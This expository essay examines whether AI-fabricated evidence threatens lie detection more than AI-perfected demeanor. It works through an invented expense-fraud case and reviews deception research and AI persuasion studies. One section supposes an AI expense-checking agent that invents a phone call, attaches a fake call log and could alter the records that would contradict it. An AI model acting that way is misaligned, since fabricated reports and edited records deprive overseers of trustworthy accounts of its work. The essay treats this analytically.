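# AI-fabricated evidence and the detection of lies

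## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Research on lie detection studies how people tell false statements from true ones. For decades, researchers focused on the liar's behavior, such as an averted gaze, long pauses or restless hands. Newer work emphasizes documents, witnesses and facts that the listener already knows. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio and video on request) could help a liar perform more convincingly or forge evidence. According to one argument, forged evidence is the greater danger because people usually catch liars through evidence.

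An invented example will illustrate the terms. Martin, a salesman, tells Ines in the accounts department that he spent a night at a hotel in Leeds and paid £140 for the room. In fact, he slept at home in Bristol. In one version, he says he lost the receipt and offers only his word. In another, he uses an image generator to create a photograph of a crumpled hotel receipt, with a date, a tax line and a total, and attaches it to his claim.

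Real employees submit AI-made receipts. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Accounting Today, 2026) reports that AppZen, whose software checks expense claims, found no AI-made receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025, but that by the middle of May 2026 AI tools had produced 70.8% of them. The 1,471 AI-made receipts behind that figure totaled $148,143, or about $100 each. The percentage covers only the fakes that one vendor caught. Nearly all of those used to be made from ready-made templates, so some of the rise may come from forgers switching tools. Treasury News Network quotes AppZen's co-founder as saying that fakes are still "an extremely small percentage" of all receipts.

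### Lies, cues, demeanor and content

Martin is lying under the traditional philosophical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out. He makes a statement to another person that he believes is false, and he intends that person to believe it. An honest mistake about the date would not be a lie, because the definition depends on what he believes. His claim is still a lie if he types it into expense software instead of telling Ines. The entry allows for lying to people through a machine, and gives the example of entering false answers at a cash machine.

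Deceiving is broader than lying because it doesn't require a statement. A man who wears a wedding ring to pass as married deceives people without telling them anything. One definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry requires that the deceiver intentionally cause a false belief "by bringing about evidence on the basis of which" the other person holds it. Under this definition, someone who gets a friend to read an existing book that claims to prove there are vampires in England has not deceived the friend, but someone who writes such a book to mislead the friend has. Forging a hotel receipt clearly fits the definition.

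*Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) distinguishes several things that researchers on lying often treat as one. A behavioral cue is a specific, observable behavior that someone takes as a sign of lying. To catch Martin, Ines could count how often he looks away, time his pauses, or note how few details he gives. Demeanor is the overall impression that many such behaviors create together, such as Martin seeming relaxed, friendly and sure of himself. These behaviors tend to occur together, so Levine objects to treating each as an independent sign. He also thinks demeanor misleads listeners in predictable ways, because many people's manner does not match what they think and feel. Levine (2014) calls the tendency to seem honest, whether or not one is, an honest demeanor. Some people have this tendency strongly, and Martin may be one of them.

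Content is the meaning of what Martin says. Context is what Ines has to know to understand it and think critically about it, for instance that the customer in Leeds had moved the meeting to a video call. Levine uses details to show how content differs from a cue. Suppose Martin mentions that he had breakfast on the hotel's terrace. A listener who adds this to a count of details has recorded a cue. If the listener instead asks what the detail is, and knows that the hotel has no terrace, she has used content in context and is close to the truth. Levine also treats plausibility as a matter of content in context, although other researchers class it as a cue. Plausibility belongs to what the speaker says, and it changes as the listener learns more. The story of the hotel night, for example, is quite plausible until Ines hears about the video call.

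Ines's knowledge of the meeting is one piece of non-behavioral information. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, use the term for knowledge that goes beyond the sender's behavior during the deceptive exchange and that contradicts the statement. Their examples are physical evidence, reports from other people, the listener's own knowledge and the liar's later confession. Confessing is also behavior, but it comes after the exchange in which the lie was told. A forged receipt supports a statement instead of contradicting it, so the term needs a slightly wider meaning here, covering anything beyond the speaker's behavior that bears on whether the statement is true or false. This includes motive, which in this case is £140. Evidence-based lie detection means judging a statement by comparing it with such information.

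Fabricated evidence is a document, recording, image, record or piece of testimony that someone has made or altered to support a false claim. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* mentions employees who used AI to recreate a receipt they had lost. If the purchase was genuine, the recreated receipt is a forgery and may well break company rules, but it isn't fabricated evidence in this sense because it doesn't lead anyone to a false belief about the purchase. Fabricated corroboration is the use of several fabricated items that seem to support the same claim independently. Martin adds a booking email and a text message from a colleague who "saw him at breakfast", and Ines now seems to have three independent confirmations, although Martin made them all.

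### The truth-default

Ines may believe Martin without comparing his claim with anything. The truth-default is the habit of believing what one is told unless something prompts suspicion. Levine's *When to believe lies* treats it as the normal condition of human communication, in which the possibility of a lie usually doesn't even come to mind. Levine considers the habit useful, because people who had to verify every statement would get nothing done and most speakers are honest anyway, though it lets an occasional lie through. An obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a warning from a third person, or a clash with what the listener knows can all break the default, sometimes long after the lie. The psychologist Chris Street offers a rival explanation, the adaptive lie detector account, in which belief is an informed guess. When listeners have nothing more telling to go on, they rely on the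 fact that people are usually honest. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares the two theories and finds that they predict much the same behavior from different mechanisms. Martin's forged receipt helps him under both. In Levine's theory, it removes a possible prompt for suspicion, since a missing receipt would invite a question. In Street's, it looks like specific evidence that this particular claim is true. Either way, the receipt may help Martin without anybody examining it closely.

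### Offered and found evidence

Martin's receipt is offered evidence, meaning that the person making the claim supplies it. Found evidence is evidence that the listener comes across or seeks out independently of that person. In an example of found evidence from Sánchez and colleagues, Lucy tells her boyfriend John that she has to study all weekend. Some days later John, who suspected nothing, sees a Facebook picture of Lucy dancing at a party that Saturday night. The picture is strong evidence because Lucy had no say in whether it existed or whether John saw it.

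People have long trusted evidence less when it might be forged. *“But I Wasn’t There!” The Alibis of DNA Exonerees* (Heath, Stein and Afiouni, 2021) describes a system for grading alibis that two psychologists proposed in 2004. An alibi is stronger in this system when the person vouching for it has less reason to lie (a stranger counts for more than a girlfriend) and when the physical evidence behind it is harder to fabricate. A cash receipt is given as an example of evidence that is easy to fabricate, and video footage as an example of evidence that is hard to fabricate. If software makes footage as easy to fabricate as a receipt, footage should drop to the receipt's grade.

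Found evidence is harder to fake. Martin would have to guess where Ines will look, then plant something in a place he doesn't control. Fabricating evidence also doesn't remove the genuine traces of his evening. Even a convincing receipt for a room in Leeds won't erase a colleague's memory that Martin joined the next morning's call from his own kitchen.

Offered evidence can look like found evidence. Suppose Ines checks the receipt by calling the phone number printed on it. She believes she is consulting the hotel, but if Martin put a friend's number there, he is still supplying the evidence. Forgery can also weaken found evidence without altering it. Once everyone knows how easily software can make a photograph, Lucy can claim that the party picture is a fake. The advantage a liar gains when people can dismiss genuine evidence in this way is called the liar's dividend.

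*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini 2020) is a forerunner of the whole argument and deals almost entirely with found evidence. Deepfakes are recordings that machine learning has fabricated so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. Rini argued that genuine recordings act as a backstop for testimony, the practice of learning things from what other people tell us. Sometimes recordings correct testimony outright. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office let the public hear him order the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. More often, Rini thinks, the effect is indirect, and speakers take more care with the truth because somebody might have recorded the event. Both effects depend on people trusting recordings. Deepfakes were not yet entirely convincing when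 she wrote, and she warned about what would follow once they improved. She limited the point to public events, where people expect cameras. The present argument extends it to private claims like Martin's, and from recordings to every kind of document and record.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Evidence and context expose most of the lies that people catch.
2. Demeanor exposes few lies, so a liar who perfects it gains little.
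3. AI makes convincing evidence cheap to fabricate.
4. People and detection tools often fail to notice the fabrication.

The conclusion is that the main danger of AI deception lies in fabricated evidence.

All four premises are empirical, and each could turn out to be partly true. Studies of how people caught lies in their own lives support premise 1. Sánchez and colleagues read these studies as showing that non-behavioral information exposed far more lies than behavior did. The premise covers only lies that someone caught, and researchers can't ask people how they would have detected lies they still believe.

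Premise 2 makes two claims, and the one after the "so" needs its own support. If nervousness rarely gives liars away, getting rid of it rarely saves a liar from being caught. But a warm and confident manner might still make people believe him, and a person everybody believes faces few checks.

Testimony from people who deal with fraud supports premise 3. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), from a British professional body for accountants, warns that anyone can use free AI tools to fabricate convincing evidence of an expense in seconds. The University of Technology Sydney's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) says that fraudsters hide this kind of crime mainly by creating fake documents or altering files, which AI makes easier. Forgery was possible before AI, and Martin could have bought a template, so the premise needs AI to have lowered the cost or the skill required by enough to matter.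 Working out how much a receipt still proves after such a change requires a calculation with probabilities.

Premise 4 depends heavily on what "notice" means. ICAEW describes AI-made claims as slipping through companies' checking systems, which suggests that the forgeries look right, but Ines could still catch Martin without seeing anything wrong with the image. She might examine the file's provenance data, the information attached to a file or recoverable from it about where it came from and how it was changed. She might look up the hotel's number herself and ask whether it issued the receipt, which would make the receipt an authenticated record, one whose issuer and integrity she can check. Or she might use cross-source verification, checking his claim against sources that he does not control, such as the log of the video call. The conclusion follows only if these checks also fail or are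 not worth doing for £140.

There is also a gap between premises 1 and 3. Liars are caught by evidence that contradicts their story, most of which other people find, whereas AI most readily fabricates supporting evidence for the liar to offer. The argument therefore works only if supporting forgeries keep people from searching for contradictions or outweigh the contradictions that turn up. The truth-default makes the first quite believable, while the second depends on what other evidence the listener can get. The word "main" in the conclusion also compares fabricated evidence only with a flawless manner. The premises don't cover other things AI could do for a liar, such as telling the same lie to a million people in an afternoon.

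### Two kinds of liar

"AI deception" covers two situations, and the invented case has so far shown only the one in which a person uses AI as a forging tool. Martin believes his claim is false and wants Ines to accept it. The image generator plays about the same role in the lie as a printer would.

The other situation is an AI system that makes false claims of its own. Suppose the company has expenses checked by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent reports that it phoned the hotel and that the hotel confirmed the booking, and it attaches a log of the call. No call took place, and nobody told the agent to invent one. Whether this is a lie in the traditional sense depends on whether the agent can believe a statement is false and intend someone to accept it, which is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers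 reserve the word "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intention. That word fits the agent either way, because Ines ends up with the same false belief.

The premises apply somewhat differently to the agent. A written report has no face or voice, so Ines can judge demeanor only from its wording. She can allow for the £140 that Martin stands to gain, but the agent has no motive she could easily name. Everything the agent writes about its own work, including the call log, is offered evidence. Found evidence would be the telephone company's record, or the hotel's answer when Ines rings it herself. If the agent also has permission to edit the company's files, it can change the records where she would otherwise have found the contradiction, whereas Martin would have to break into the system to do that.

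## How do people catch lies outside the laboratory?

In a typical laboratory experiment on lying, volunteers watch recordings of strangers and decide immediately, from behavior alone, who is lying. They are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary life, people usually know the speaker, can ask others, and can change their minds a month later. Premise 1, that evidence and context expose most of the lies people catch, is about these everyday conditions. Researchers have tested it mainly by asking people how they caught a lie.

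### Remembered lies

Park, Levine, McCornack and colleagues (2002) began this line of research with *How People Really Detect Lies*. They asked 194 college students to recall a lie they had discovered and describe how they had found out and how long it had taken them to be sure. The researchers classified each discovery by its source, which could be information from third parties, physical evidence, a confession, a conflict with what the student already knew, the liar's behavior when telling the lie, or a combination of these. Behavior played some part in 11% of the discoveries and was the only source in about 2%. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and the students typically found out hours, weeks or months after hearing the lie.

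Novotny, Carr, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, asked 75 American students the same question. Physical evidence had exposed 37% of their lies, third parties 36%, confessions 15% and prior knowledge 7%. One student named behavior alone. Masip and Herrero (2015) asked 22 community members and 21 police officers about lies in their personal lives, and both groups mentioned behavior much more often than the students did.

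In *How People Really Suspect Lies*, Masip and Sánchez (2019) combined the results of several studies in a small meta-analysis, using a weighted average. They counted indicators, the separate things that each person said had revealed the lie.

| Sample | Indicators | Behavioral | Non-behavioral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, students | 266 | 8% | 91% |
| Masip and Herrero, community members | 32 | 47% | 50% |
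| Masip and Herrero, police officers | 39 | 33% | 62% |
| Novotny and colleagues, students (second study) | 93 | 14% | 86% |
| Weighted average by Masip and Sánchez | 430 | 17% | 82% |

The groups vary widely around the average, with behavior accounting for 8% of the indicators in one and 47% in another. There were too few studies for Masip and Sánchez to work out why. Park's students also supplied well over half of the indicators. Non-behavioral indicators outnumber behavioral ones in every group, but only by 16 to 15 among the community members. That lead looks safer when lies are counted instead of indicators, because 16 of those 22 people mentioned some non-behavioral information and only nine mentioned behavior.

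People who catch liars for a living seem to use both behavior and other information. When police officers described lies from their work, 95% of the cases involved non-behavioral information and 38% involved behavior. Levine and Daiku found a similar pattern among customs agents, 98% of whom mentioned evidence or the content of what the traveler said and 43% of whom mentioned behavior. Masip and Sánchez left the customs agents out of their average, partly because Levine and Daiku had counted contradictions within the traveler's own story as content, whereas the other studies would class them as behavior.

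### Ten weeks of lies

Everyone in these studies was describing a lie from memory, and many probably picked a memorable one. Sánchez and colleagues tried to avoid this by having students report lies as they caught them, over ten weeks. Thirty students signed up, but five never reported anything, so the analysis covered 19 women and six men with an average age of 20. Whenever they felt they had caught somebody lying to them face to face, they described the lie in an online form, including when they heard it and when and how they caught it.

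They reported 67 lies. On average, they rated their confidence that each was a lie at 4.5 out of 5 and the importance of its topic at 2.5 out of 5.

In 41 cases (61%), the student had suspected nothing until something revealed the lie. The students named 58 indicators for these unexpected discoveries, and 48 of them (83%) were non-behavioral. These were evidence (22), conflicts with what the student knew (11), information from a third person (9), confessions (5) and the liar's general honesty (1).

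The students suspected the other 26 lies before they confirmed them, and in these cases they often looked at behavior. They described 44 strategies for checking their suspicions. Of these, 23 sought non-behavioral information, 14 sought behavioral cues, and seven involved simply asking the liar, which may have been meant to get a confession or to reveal nerves. The students found 16 of the 19 non-behavioral strategies they rated useful, but only seven of the 14 behavioral ones. The coders had originally classed the seven cases of asking the liar as behavioral, and before the researchers corrected this, the gap was smaller but in the same direction.

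Students caught 29 of the lies (43%) within ten minutes, 14 more on the same day, 10 the next day, and 14 after two days or longer. They caught lies much faster than people in Park's study, where delays of weeks or months were common. This may be because people more easily remember lies that fooled them for a long time.

Data from Sánchez and colleagues suggested that students caught more lies from people they could easily interact with. Partners, flatmates, classmates and others whom the student could readily meet told 54 of the 67 lies. The researchers had expected students to catch more lies from people they were emotionally close to.

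### Adding context in an experiment

The diary and memory studies cannot measure accuracy, because the researchers had no independent way of knowing which statements were false. Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) ran eight experiments in which they did know. Some observers had only the speaker's behavior to judge by, and others also had information about the context. According to Sánchez and colleagues, accuracy was 57% with behavior alone and 75% with context. In one case the context was a few facts about a crime, such as where it happened and what the thief stole. Street (2015) adds in *ALIED* that the context helped only when the researchers encouraged people to attend to it.

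Bond, Howard, Hutchison and Masip (2013) went further by separating the sight of the speaker from knowledge of the speaker's incentive to lie or tell the truth. Observers who only saw the speaker were right 51% of the time. Those who also knew the incentive were right 76% of the time, and those who knew the incentive but didn't see the speaker were right 97% of the time.

The 97% accuracy may not carry over to ordinary life. Street describes the incentive in this experiment as a perfectly diagnostic cue, so anyone who relied on it completely would have scored 100%. Motives in ordinary life are much less informative. Martin would gain £140 from a false hotel claim, but a colleague who really did sleep in Leeds would claim the same £140.

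The fall from 97% to 76% is perhaps more surprising, since the group that did worse had more information. Sánchez and colleagues think that behavior attracts attention even when better evidence is available. Street argues that using behavior was not misguided, because accuracy remained impressive. But observers with behavior alone scored 51%, so the incentive must account for nearly all of that accuracy, and looking at the speaker made people worse at using it.

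The experimenters in these studies gave observers true context, and the observers had no reason to doubt it. This matters for the argument about forgery because people who give accurate context this much weight would probably also give a lot of weight to context that a liar has invented.

### Why outside facts beat internal contradictions

Researchers say a statement has "correspondence" when it agrees with outside facts and "coherence" when its parts agree with each other. A detective who asks for the same story three times and looks for differences is testing coherence. According to Levine's truth-default theory, correspondence is normally the better sign of truth, and Blair, Reimer and Levine (2018) also argue for "the superiority of correspondence over coherence".

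Martin makes up his whole story, so he can keep it short, rehearse it and remove anything that doesn't fit. An honest traveler may well muddle the dates or say he ate at seven and later say eight. Looking for contradictions will therefore miss a careful liar and catch some honest people with poor memories. But to pass a test of correspondence, Martin's story has to match facts he didn't choose and may not know about. Even a consistent story fails once Ines knows about the video call.

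The test requires the listener to know something relevant. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) mentions an experiment in which students judged interviews with close to chance accuracy, but were 69% accurate when the interviews were about issues on their own campus. The students could presumably compare what they heard with what they knew about the campus.

Testing correspondence also requires the outside facts to be reliable. Sánchez and colleagues describe the listener as comparing the statement with "[presumably] reliable information", and forgery exploits that presumption. When Ines checks Martin's story against a receipt he forged to go with it, the match shows only that he is consistent. Although the check looks like a test of correspondence, it is in effect a test of coherence, which Martin has had every chance to prepare for.

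### Two theories of the listener

Truth-default theory and Street's adaptive lie detector account both allow that evidence can be a better guide to lies than behavior. Street distinguishes individuating information, which bears on one particular statement, from context-general information, which bears on statements of many kinds. In an example from Sánchez and colleagues, Mark tells Lara that he has never been to France, but she has seen a picture of him next to the Eiffel Tower. The picture is individuating information. Lara's belief that Mark is usually honest is context-general, and so is a customer's belief that salespeople often lie.

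According to Street, people judging whether someone is lying rely more on their general knowledge as information about the particular case becomes less telling. Street and three colleagues tested this in 2016 by making the case-specific cues less informative, and participants did shift toward the general information.

Levine and Street describe the adaptive account as broadly Bayesian: listeners weigh each piece of information by how informative they think it is. In this account, listeners use the same process to decide that a statement is true or that it is a lie, whereas in truth-default theory only a judgment that it is a lie needs a trigger.

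Street offers some evidence against a fixed default. People who expect lies, such as police officers, lean toward disbelief, and experiments suggest that disbelieving can be as quick and effortless as believing. People's bias toward answering "true" also shrinks when they may answer "unsure", as one would expect if the bias had been partly guessing. Street also objects that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that leads to disbelief can count as a trigger afterwards, it is hard to see what result would refute the theory. Street admits that his own account doesn't explain how people choose between two pieces of individuating information. The observers in Bond's experiment who had both an incentive and a face to judge had to make that choice.

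The diary study fits either theory, and Sánchez and colleagues did not design it to decide between them. The unexpected discoveries seem to conflict with truth-default theory, in which a listener first becomes suspicious and then checks. The researchers reply that a strong enough trigger can raise suspicion and confirm the lie at the same moment. Street's account fits the finding that almost all the revealing information was about the particular lie, while the liar's general honesty came up only once.

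The theories may differ more about what happens once forgery is common knowledge. Suppose Ines reads that employees are generating receipts with AI. If Street is right, she should then find all receipts less informative and rely more on her general opinion of Martin, or of salesmen. The article will affect her judgment, if Levine is right, only when something about this claim makes her think it might be a lie.

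### Lies that nobody caught

The memory studies and the diary study leave out every lie that succeeded. Including four of the students who caught nothing, participants in the diary study detected roughly one lie every four weeks. Research on the frequency of lying puts the average at one or two lies per person per day, although a few prolific liars raise that average a great deal. The students therefore probably missed most of the lies they heard. The missed lies may have differed in kind from the caught ones, since a lie that leaves records is easier to expose. The 82% is a share of the indicators behind caught lies, so it can't be used to estimate how many lies evidence would expose in general.

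People may also hold back their suspicions until they have proof. Calling someone a liar on the spot can damage the accuser's own reputation, especially if the accusation is wrong (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016). Somebody with only a bad feeling has good reason to wait, and if proof turns up later, they will report the proof rather than the feeling. The method would then underestimate the role of behavior in catching lies.

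The experiments answer part of this objection. The researchers knew which statements were false, so they could count the lies that observers missed as mistakes. Giving observers context as well as behavior still raised their accuracy by 18 points in Blair's experiments and 25 in Bond's. Uncaught lies also matter less to the forgery argument than they might seem to, because a liar gains nothing from a forged document if the listener would have believed the claim without it.

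The participants may also have been wrong. The diary students were very confident, but that doesn't show that their accusations were true. Sánchez and colleagues reply that they were studying how people try to detect lies, and that popular belief would have pushed the answers toward behavior, which people all over the world think gives liars away. Masip and Herrero's participants said they thought so too, just before describing lies they had caught mostly by other means.

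The samples are small, and most participants were students. The reliance on students is less of a concern because police officers and customs agents, who have practice from their work, also relied mainly on evidence and content. But the diary lies were mostly minor and between people who knew each other, so we can apply the findings to expense fraud or insurance claims only by analogy.

### A study that found the opposite

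In *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, Sánchez and Masip (2020) did not get the usual result. They asked 70 students, most of them in criminology, how lies can be detected, and then how they had detected lies themselves. Some students described a single lie, some described several, and some said how they caught lies in general.

The students' experiences differed from their beliefs. In the group that described one lie, the average number of non-behavioral indicators rose from 0.3 when the students stated their beliefs to 1.8 when they described what had happened, while the average number of behavioral cues fell from 4.8 to 3.1. Behavioral cues still outnumbered non-behavioral indicators in this group and in the other two.

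Sánchez and Masip suggest two reasons. First, many students seem to have listed what made them suspicious along with what exposed the lie. One student wrote about a friend who gave vague answers about a visit to the doctor and kept changing the subject. The student eventually asked the friend's sister, who said that doctors suspected cancer, and the friend then admitted having hidden it. The friend's evasions were counted as several behavioral cues, even though the sister's information and the admission revealed the lie. Second, the question about lies in general may have drawn similar answers to the question about beliefs because the two questions were so similar.

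The second reason can't explain why behavior also led in the group that described a single lie. The first is plausible, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the results. Counting cues probably mattered too, because a nervous liar can blush, hesitate and look away, which counts as three cues, while a photograph that proves the lie counts as one. If one counts students instead, the single-lie group looks much more even, with 81% mentioning behavior and 73% mentioning non-behavioral information.

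### What starts the suspicion

Novotny and colleagues raise a different problem, with the wording of Park's question. People who are asked how they "found out" about a lie will naturally describe proof. But they may have looked for proof only because they first noticed that a friend was blushing or slow to answer. Novotny and colleagues therefore asked some students how they had discovered a lie and others how they had come to suspect one.

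In the first study, people relied on behavior alone for 1% of the lies they discovered and 43% of those they suspected. The second study counted indicators instead of lies, and behavior made up 14% of the indicators for discovered lies and 38% for suspected ones. The researchers concluded that behavior often prompts people to look for evidence, which then reveals the lie.

Masip and Sánchez agree that behavior matters more for suspecting a lie than for discovering one, but they dispute the claim that it is the main source of suspicion. In the first study, 57% of the suspected lies involved some non-behavioral information, and between 43% and 54% involved behavior (the published figures don't allow a more exact number). In the second, 62% of the suspicion indicators were non-behavioral. A remark from a third person or a detail that doesn't fit can also make someone suspicious.

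Novotny's results also don't trace any single lie from first doubt to proof, because different students described the suspicions and the discoveries. The diary comes closer, and 61% of the caught lies in it involved no earlier suspicion. A calm manner might have kept people from investigating some of the 26 other liars, but it would have done little for most of the 41 whose lies were discovered without anyone looking for them.

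### Evidence the liar does not control

A perfect forgery might not have kept most of those 41 liars from being caught either. Of the 58 indicators that revealed their lies, 42 were evidence, the student's own knowledge or information from somebody else. Sánchez and colleagues did not record who had produced each item, but liars seldom hand over evidence that exposes them, so most of the items were probably found rather than supplied by the liar.

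A forgery can make a liar's position worse if other evidence still contradicts the lie. If Lucy backed up her story of a weekend's studying with a forged library booking for Saturday night, John would have a booking and a party photograph that can't both be right. The forgery would also give him more to check than her vague story did, since a booking has a time, a place and a reference number.

Forgery is more useful to a liar when the listener is already suspicious and would stop looking if a document settled the doubt, or when the listener has little chance of finding other evidence. The students in the diary study mostly caught people they could easily meet, whose friends, rooms and classes they often shared, and evidence came to them without effort. Ines has some of this advantage because she and Martin have colleagues in common. An insurer dealing with a stranger may have little evidence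 beyond the papers the stranger sent.

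## How much could a liar gain from flawless demeanor?

Someone judging a stranger without other evidence has only the stranger's words and demeanor to go on. According to premise 2, demeanor exposes few lies even then, so a liar who perfects it gains little. For decades, experimenters have tested how well demeanor exposes lies, and their results also give a rough estimate of how much a liar could gain by perfecting it.

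### What perfect concealment is worth

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 strangers on video, watching each for just under a minute, without a polygraph or training. The average accuracy was 53.98%. Accuracy differed little between experiments, and no group of judges averaged above 73%.

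In the 207 groups for which Bond and DePaulo could separate the two rates, people correctly judged 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies. Summaries of this work usually give these figures as 61% and 47%, though the second is nearer 48%.

These two rates limit how much a liar can gain by hiding the signs of lying. Judges called 47.55% of the lies lies, but they also called 38.66% of the truths lies (100 minus 61.34). If software coached Martin until he looked and sounded exactly like an average honest traveler, his chance of being called a liar would fall from about 48% to about 39%, the same as an honest traveler's. He couldn't lower it further this way because he would have no signs of lying left to hide.

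Those nine points are a change in how many lies people catch, whereas the experiments on context measured accuracy on truths and lies together. On that scale, perfect concealment would lower judges' accuracy by about 4.4 points, from 54.4% to 50%, or chance. Context raised accuracy by 18 points in Blair's experiments and 25 in Bond's, roughly four to six times as much. The comparison is loose, since the experiments used different speakers and lies. It may well overstate the effect of demeanor, because Bond and DePaulo's judges usually heard the speaker's words too, and some of their small advantage over chance probably came from those.

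Bond and DePaulo warn against dismissing this ability. The average gap between how people judge lies and how they judge truths is about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But an effect of that size can still be of little use to Ines, who has to decide about one claim.

The average gain of nine points could be spread unevenly among liars. Levine thinks accuracy is above chance only because a small share of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away, while most people lie quite well. In the simplest version of this idea, judges always catch the bad liars and treat all other liars as they treat honest people. About 14% of liars would then have to be bad ones to produce the 47.55%. Coaching would cut a bad liar's chance of being called a liar from 100% to 39%, and the other 86% of liars would gain nothing.

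Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. They suspect that someone who worries about his credibility starts to look like the popular image of a tormented, fidgeting liar, even if he is telling the truth. Only about 40% of the groups of speakers they reviewed had any special reason to want to be believed. A suspect in a fraud inquiry has a very strong one, so he could gain more from a calm manner than these averages suggest.

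### Looking more honest than honest people

The calculation assumes that a liar can at best match the average honest person. But some honest people are awkward and look like liars, as Levine notes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), so Martin would do better to copy someone with a strongly honest demeanor.

In research published in 2011, Levine and seven colleagues found that some speakers seemed honest to almost everyone, while others aroused suspicion. Different audiences, even from different cultures, judged the speakers similarly. The researchers identified 11 behaviors and impressions that make a person seem sincere.

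Suppose judges call one of the most believable speakers a liar 15% of the time, regardless of what he says (the figure is invented). If Martin acquired that speaker's manner, his chance of being called a liar would drop by 33 points, from 48% to 15%, instead of by nine. Judges would still be no better than chance at telling his lies from his truths. A liar only needs to be believed, so Premise 2 draws too much from the low accuracy in these experiments, which measures how well people separate lies from truths.

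It is less clear how much of this depends on the speaker. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* analyzes more than 45,000 judgments, with several statements from each speaker, and finds no support for the claim that accuracy depends on who is speaking. That result is compatible with Levine's view, because if a man always seems honest, people judge his truths correctly and his lies wrongly, and the two cancel out. But the same analysis finds that variation in whether people answer "lie" or "truth" comes primarily from the judge, who accounts for 12% of it. A believable manner may therefore help Martin less with a colleague who distrusts everybody.

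Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, compared 66 behavioral cues with people's judgments in 153 samples and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A program that feeds Martin fluent answers during a video call with Ines could plausibly make him seem competent, though it would not change the fact that the hotel has no terrace.

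### Synthetic faces and voices

AI can also give a liar the face or voice of someone who doesn't exist. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) asked 223 people to rate faces for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Real faces averaged 4.48 and synthetic ones 4.82. Nightingale and Farid suggest this is because synthetic faces resemble average faces, which people tend to trust more. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) found that listeners rated AI-made voices as more dominant than human ones, but only some of them as more trustworthy.

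A third of a point is a small difference, and the photographs were not accompanied by any claims. Neither experiment shows that people would be more likely to believe a false statement from a synthetic speaker. But the results suggest that a liar who uses a synthetic face or voice loses little trust and may gain some.

Premise 2 does not cover imitating a particular person's face or voice, because the imitation is fabricated evidence of identity. If Martin phones Ines in his manager's cloned voice and approves his own claim, the voice is false evidence of who is speaking, even though it is also a manner of speech.

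### Suspicion that never starts

Judges in laboratory experiments know that some of the speakers are lying, which breaks the truth-default. Levine's favorite example of an intact default is the research assistant who poses as another participant. Real participants almost never suspect the impostor, so their accuracy is near zero, compared with 54% for the laboratory judges. The assistant needs only an ordinary manner to avoid suspicion, so a flawless one would add almost nothing.

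Demeanor can still matter because it can make somebody suspicious enough to look for evidence, as Novotny and colleagues argued. Ines may look up the log of the video call if Martin stammers when he hands in the claim, but if he chats easily about the breakfast, she may pay him without checking.

A better manner can protect a liar by making a search less likely. If it lowers the chance of a search by *s*, and a search would expose him with probability *e*, his risk of exposure falls by *s* times *e*. For example, if a search exposes two false claims in three, and a perfectly ordinary manner makes a search nine percentage points less likely, his risk falls by six points. If he has the manner of a person whom everyone believes, and it makes a search 33 points less likely, his risk falls by 22 points.

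The equation also shows that the value of demeanor depends partly on the evidence. The more evidence there is against Martin, the more he gains by giving nobody a reason to look for it. Demeanor would help him least where a search would find nothing, or where the evidence turns up without one, as it often did in the diary study.

Some disputes have no evidence to search for. Imagine that Martin really did stay in Leeds, but at a hotel above the company's limit, and says his manager approved it in a corridor. She says she didn't. Nobody else was there and neither of them wrote anything down, so Ines has only their word and their manner to go on. Courts face such cases too, and Bond and DePaulo quote model instructions for American federal juries that tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". If software made Martin or his manager more believable than most honest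 people, it could decide the dispute without a forged document.

### Persuasion without a face or voice

Much of what an AI-assisted liar sends is text, which has no face or voice but can still sound warm or confident. Two sets of experiments on political persuasion help separate the effect of a text's tone from that of its claims. In both, participants rated their agreement with a policy, chatted with a person or chatbot that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again.

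In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in Britain and randomly varied the persuasion strategy. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which rely on sympathy or shared values, did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point. Strategies that put more checkable claims into a conversation generally persuaded more, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points.

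*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

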